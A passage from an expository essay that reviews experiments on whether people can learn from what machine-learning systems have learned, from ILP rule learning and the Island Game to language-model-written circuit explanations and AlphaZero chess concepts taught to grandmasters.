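Their experiment partly tests whether the neurologists' beliefs were mere prejudice. If they were, forcing the program to respect them should have reduced its accuracy, and it did not. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that mistakes on the tests counted as signs of health, accuracy fell by two and a half points to 88.1 percent. The data therefore supported the neurologists' expectations better than their opposites. But because the loss was so small, accuracy is a weak safeguard against rules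 that make no medical sense.

The same constraints would have had a different effect on the pneumonia data. Doctors would have declared that asthma can only raise the risk, and the program would have had to ignore asthma because the data linked it to lower risk. The asthma rule would never have appeared, so nobody would have had a reason to ask about intensive care or look for similar patterns. Experts can also only constrain effects they think of beforehand, and they noticed the effect of chest pain only because of the GAM.

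A fault that agrees with expectations is harder to catch. If the jump at age 86 in the pneumonia GAM reflects how doctors treat very old patients, it is an effect of treatment, like the asthma pattern. But people expect the risk of death to rise with age, so the curve would satisfy a monotonicity constraint, and a doctor checking for surprises would probably pass over it.

Experts sometimes accept a model that contradicts them. The pneumonia doctors took the asthma rule seriously enough to look for its cause. By Michie's account, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen replaced his own soybean rules with the machine's, although the two sets disagreed about rainfall for one disease. In both cases the experts could see which statement conflicted with their knowledge. The neurologists, by contrast, only gave each list a score, which cannot distinguish a wrong rule from a merely unexpected one.

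Pazzani and colleagues planned a softer version of their constraints, in which the program prefers conditions that agree with the expert but may use one that doesn't if nothing else is informative enough. Any remaining violation would then have strong support in the data. But it could still have the same kind of cause as the asthma rule, so someone who knows how the data were produced would have to explain it before anyone acted on it.

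## Can people learn from what a machine has learned?

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that people who are given what a machine has learned do better than people who have only studied the data. Starting in 2016, Stephen Muggleton in London, Ute Schmid in Bamberg and their colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people do better.

For the second of them, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave the comparison a name. The explanatory effect of a learned model is

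average score after the machine's explanation − average score after the examples alone,

where both groups answer new questions on the same subject. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Suppose people average 9 out of 15 with an explanation and 11 without it. A test that measured only how well people apply the model would give the 9, which looks respectable, and would miss the two correct answers that the explanation cost them.

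Doing a task with a machine's help is also different from learning from it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better while they had an AI assistant but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. The better people did with the assistant, the worse they tended to do alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Even so, people who had used the assistant rated their success in the later rounds higher than people who had never had it did.

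### An invented chemistry

For their first experiment on the criterion, Muggleton and colleagues wanted a problem that no student could know anything about beforehand, so they disguised the "grandparent" relation from their family experiment as chemistry. Students read 21 observations (for example, that reaction q1 turns substance ab into substance ac) and ten test results, which listed five pairs of substances as "exothermic" and five as not.

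The ILP program Metagol learned four rules from these results. Under these rules, X and Y are exothermic if X turns into some substance Z and Z turns into Y. Each of these two steps can be reaction q1 or q2, which gives four rules. For example, ae and ap are exothermic because q1 turns ae into aj and then turns aj into ap. The pair aj and ap is one step apart and the pair ab and aq is three steps apart, so neither is exothermic. To find the rule unaided, a student has to trace the chains for all ten pairs and notice that only their length matters.

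The 43 participants studied cognitive science at the University of Osnabrück. Of these, 22 worked with the examples alone, tried to write down the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven more. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, to make the effort comparable, and then saw the rules.

| Group | Score from examples alone | Score after seeing the rules |
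|---|---|---|
| Examples first | 1.76 of 7 | 5.24 of 7 |
| Rules at once | not tested | 4.33 of 7 |

Only one of the 22 students found the rule unaided. Nine did not attempt to write one, and the others wrote rules that were too narrow or too broad. One student, for instance, wrote only one of the four rules.

Students in the first group gained 3.48 points, but part of this may be due to practice, since they had already answered seven similar questions. The second group had no such practice and still averaged 2.57 points above the unaided score, so practice can't explain the whole gain. The 0.91-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

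The unaided score is harder to interpret because it is below the 3.0 points expected from guessing, so students must often have chosen "don't know". If they had all guessed instead, the second group's advantage would have been about 1.3 points, half the actual difference. Unlike in the family experiment, the researchers apparently kept students who mostly chose "don't know", but they left the one successful student out of the averages, whose perfect score would have raised the unaided average to 2.0.

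All the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language in which Metagol writes its rules. People who had never seen Prolog might have gained nothing from the rules. As in the family experiment, the students could probably see the rules while they answered.

Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to apply once stated. The size of the effect depends on how hard the relation is to discover. If the relation had been called "grandparent", with "father" and "mother" in place of q1 and q2, most students would have recognised it from the examples and learned little from the rules.

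### Help and harm in a board game

Ai and colleagues went from classifying pairs to choosing moves in a game. They began with noughts and crosses and tested undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. None of these groups showed a consistent effect. The adults mostly knew the game already, and the researchers thought the pupils had been overwhelmed.

They then disguised the game as well. In the Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The eight ways to win correspond to the rows, columns and diagonals of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this. A program named MIPlain learned a strategy for the first player, which in plain English is:

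- To win in one move, complete a set of three.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair and leaves you able to create two pairs after your opponent has blocked it.

A pair is two members of a set whose third member is still free. Two pairs win because the opponent can block only one.

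Everyone learned the rules of the game and the idea of a pair, then chose moves in 15 positions. They practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, then chose moves in another 15. During practice, half of them also saw explanations in words and pictures of why the right move worked and where the wrong one led. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, selected from 90 because their first scores were close to the average.

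| Position | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | none found |
| Win in two moves | beneficial (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | harmful (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The researchers ran three tests, one for each kind of position. A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it. They also repeated the experiment with students in Bamberg, but that analysis included only seven people with explanations and two without, too few to draw a conclusion.

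Some participants also wrote down why they had made particular moves. Among people recruited online, only 2 of 37 answers about two-move wins described the strategy well when the person had seen the explanations, and 1 of 33 when they had not. The Bamberg students did better, with 9 of 23 good descriptions after seeing the explanations and 1 of 9 without them. These figures understate what people knew, because the researchers asked first about moves that were wrong or hesitant. Still, the explanations seem to have improved the online group's moves more than its descriptions of the strategy. Nobody in any group gave a good description of how to win in three moves.

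### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues account for the pattern with two conditions that an explanation must meet to help. They call the range in which both conditions hold the cognitive window, a version of Michie's human window that can be calculated.

The first condition limits how much there is to learn. It treats the learner as someone who searches through possible sets of rules. In the game, each rule follows one of four templates and has up to three blanks, and each blank can hold one of two basic relations (making a move and counting pairs). That allows 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules, and a strategy of n rules is one of 32ⁿ possibilities:

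| Rules in the strategy | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules to write out in full. If a strategy is too large for a group of people, they learn only part of it, and the researchers expect this to leave them worse off than if they had worked out their own approach.

Under the second condition, an explanation can help only if it takes less effort to use than the simplest solution that relies on the rules of the game alone. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind at every step. A board counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Working out a single move comes to 34: 12 for the question (the word "move", the old board and the unknown new one), 21 for the answer with both boards filled in, and 1 for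 confirming it.

For a win in one move, the explanation is the simplest solution, so it saves no effort. For a win in two, a player without the explanation has to imagine every reply the opponent might make, while a player who counts pairs only has to look at one board.

This account fits the results partly because the researchers based it on data from the same experiment. They estimated from the written descriptions that the online group could cope with two rules and the students with four, then used these limits to explain why seven rules did harm. A proper test would estimate the limit with one group and one game, then use it to predict which explanations will harm people in a different group and game.

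### Merging before sorting

The group's third experiment, in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether the order of lessons matters. People had to sort fruits by weight using only a balance that compared two at a time. Using fruits in place of numbers kept people from reading off the values.

Merge sort is an efficient way to put fruits in order of weight. It builds on a simpler skill, merging two rows that are already in order. Suppose one row has fruits of weight 2 and 5 and the other has 1 and 3. A person compares the first fruit in each row and moves the lighter one, 1, to a new row. Repeating this, they move 2 and then 3, and put 5 at the end. Merge sort starts with single fruits, merges them into ordered pairs, merges the pairs into fours, and continues until one row is left.

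The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were near the average. About half learned merging before sorting, and the others learned sorting first. In each group, some saw explanations of merging, based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. Nobody received an explanation of sorting. People were scored on how closely their final order matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. A row of six with the heaviest fruit in third place and the rest in order would score 0.66.

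People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill. The cognitive window had predicted this for merging, because the machine's procedure is already the simplest one available. Here the prediction came before the result, but the result confirms it only weakly, because an experiment with about 20 people in each group can easily miss a modest benefit.

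The researchers explain the effect of order by the size of the search. Someone who already knows how to merge can describe sorting with three rules and a vocabulary of eight relations, which by the researchers' measure gives 8³ = 512 possibilities. Someone who doesn't needs five rules and six relations, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776. Knowing how to merge therefore adds relations to choose from but leaves far fewer combinations to try. Predicate invention reduces a program's search in the same way.

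Recent practice is a simpler explanation. Everyone took the sorting test last. People who had started with merging had just practised sorting, while the others had practised it earlier and then spent time on merging. The researchers acknowledge that the effects of recent practice are difficult to remove from a study of task order. A delay before the final test, or a third group that practised sorting twice, would have helped separate the two explanations.

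They also compared the pairs of fruits that people chose to weigh with the comparisons that standard sorting programs make. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 used something like quick sort at least once in training, and 13 did in the test. (Quick sort picks one fruit, separates the lighter ones from the heavier ones, and repeats this within each pile.) But the training had four sorting problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use it in the test. If every answer had the same 17.5 percent chance of resembling quick sort, about 11 of the 20 people would use it at least once in four problems and about 16 would in eight, so the number could rise by about as much without any change in strategy.

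The evidence for merge sort is stronger. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from 2 to 9, and its share of all answers rose from 2.5 to 10 percent. Some of them may well have worked out merge sort from merging, its main component. But their merge-sort answers were not significantly more accurate than their others, and the group that also saw the explanations hardly used merge sort.

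### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers turned the learned rules into sentences by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*, first posted in 2025, Muggleton and colleagues used language models to write the sentences instead.

The subject was finding faults in electrical circuits. Each circuit had exactly one faulty gate, which kept a light bulb from turning on. A person could connect an extra battery at one point and see whether the bulb lit, which showed whether the fault lay before or after that point. The best first test divides the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven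 yields 0.54. People scored higher the closer their choice came to the best available test.

Hopper, an ILP program, learned this strategy in five steps, each using a concept invented in an earlier one. Two language models then described the learned programs in English, a third combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models scored it for qualities such as helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail. These explanations scored higher than those written by a single language model. For the Island Game and for merging, explanations produced this way also scored higher than the handwritten ones from the earlier experiments.

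The researchers checked the highest-scoring quarter of the explanations by hand before choosing which to show people. The check was needed because several high-scoring explanations for one task ignored the structure of the circuit. One explanation gave a method that fails in many circuits, but the three judges still gave it 8, 6 and 9.

The trial had 144 participants after exclusions. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 from examples and the language models' explanations, and 42 from examples and short explanations that experts had written from the same learned programs. All then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three subjects (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

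The researchers then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who started well, those given the experts' texts did better on circuits than those given only examples, by slightly more than one standard deviation (p = 0.046). The language models' texts gave no such advantage. This result justifies little more than another experiment. The researchers identified strong starters by their performance on the first trial, which apparently came after the lessons and so may already reflect their effect. The benefit also appeared in different people for each subject. For the ordered list, it appeared among strong starters who read slowly, and for the harder water problems, it appeared among strong starters who read quickly. Chance patterns tend to shift in this way when researchers divide a sample repeatedly.

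Muggleton and colleagues suspect that the language models' texts were too long for the task. The experts' advice on choosing a test is 38 words long and amounts to picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' version is more than 300 words long, introduces four named tools, such as a "Group Size Calculator", and repeats several times that a balanced division is best. By the second condition of the cognitive window, people may have found it easier to solve the problem than to apply the explanation.

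Besides its length, the language models' text for the second lesson, which people read in the trial, seems to have another fault: it is wrong for circuits with branches. Suppose a bulb needs current from two branches, with gate 1 on one and gate 2 on the other, and someone connects the extra battery just after gate 2. If the bulb lights up, gate 2 is faulty and gate 1 works. The experts' text leads to this answer because it groups the gates whose current all flows to the test point. The language models' text instead groups the gates that get all their current from the test point. Neither gate does, so a reader would still suspect both. In a circuit with a single line of gates, the two texts divide the gates the same way, which may be why the check didn't catch the error.

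The study shows that high ratings from language models do not guarantee that people will learn. It does not quite show that the judges rated the worse teacher higher, because they apparently used the experts' texts about circuits only as reference answers and never scored them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might write shorter and more accurate explanations. But a judge instructed to give credit for depth and detail would still rate long texts higher.

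*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports more encouraging results for language models as stand-ins for people. In one of its comparisons, eight models ranked explanations in exactly the same order as the human results did. Such agreement is useful for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't show whether the best one teaches people anything.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

All four experiments began with a symbolic program, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from a black box in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person.

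AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers recorded the activity of its internal units along the continuation it preferred and along inferior ones. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along an inferior one. Such a list represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. Schut and colleagues call it a concept, although at this stage it is only a set of numbers.

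To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that patterns in AlphaZero's games could represent better than patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

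The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slower but preserves White's advantage.

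| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls totalling 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it comes from four people, and the fourth improved by a single puzzle.

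A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. When the pupil was a network, the researchers compared training on positions that shared a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the network learned more from the former. Without a similar comparison for people, the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or that the answer in this study was usually a strange-looking move. The researchers mention this possibility but think such experienced players would be less prone to it than others. They also note that the later puzzles may have differed in difficulty from the earlier ones, and describe the result as a proof of concept.

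### Does the model have to be symbolic?

Michie's definition requires symbolic form, so AlphaZero cannot be an ultra-strong learner however much it teaches people. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study also received only solved examples, and the method produces no names or descriptions for the concepts. For the explanatory effect, they are comparable to the people who studied examples alone, except that a machine chose and solved their examples.

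If the grandmasters' gains are real, people can learn from a black box without anyone first turning what it has learned into rules. But examples alone taught the chemistry students almost nothing. Much of the difference is probably due to the learners. Grandmasters see a position in terms of weaknesses, sacrifices and plans, and can look for what two puzzles have in common, while the students had only q1, q2 and a list of two-letter codes. Schut and colleagues say that they relied on the grandmasters' ability to interpret examples, and that other fields might need new language to pass on what a machine has learned.

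Symbolic form also does not guarantee that people will learn. The three-move strategy in the Island Game was symbolic and did harm. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues on an even simpler model, the standard one-line formula for blood alcohol. People trained with one of three kinds of explanation and then made predictions for new cases. They were right 59.0 percent of the time after control explanations, 61.4 percent after explanations of what had caused the result, and 63.6 percent after explanations of what would have changed it, so the best kind added less than five points over the control.

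People also did part of the teaching in the symbolic experiments. Only the chemistry students read the program itself. For the game and for sorting, researchers had rewritten the rules as sentences and pictures, and in the circuit trial only the texts that experts wrote showed any sign of a benefit. An expert who managed to understand a neural network's strategy could also describe it in 38 words.

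The symbolic program makes those words easier to check. The second circuit lesson appears to contain a mistake, which a reader can find by comparing the text with the program Hopper learned, where the current is followed in the opposite direction. Schut and colleagues described one of AlphaZero's concepts as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warned that their description might not capture it fully. They could compare it only with a list of weights, and a grandmaster who understood the concept slightly differently would have to test that idea in play.
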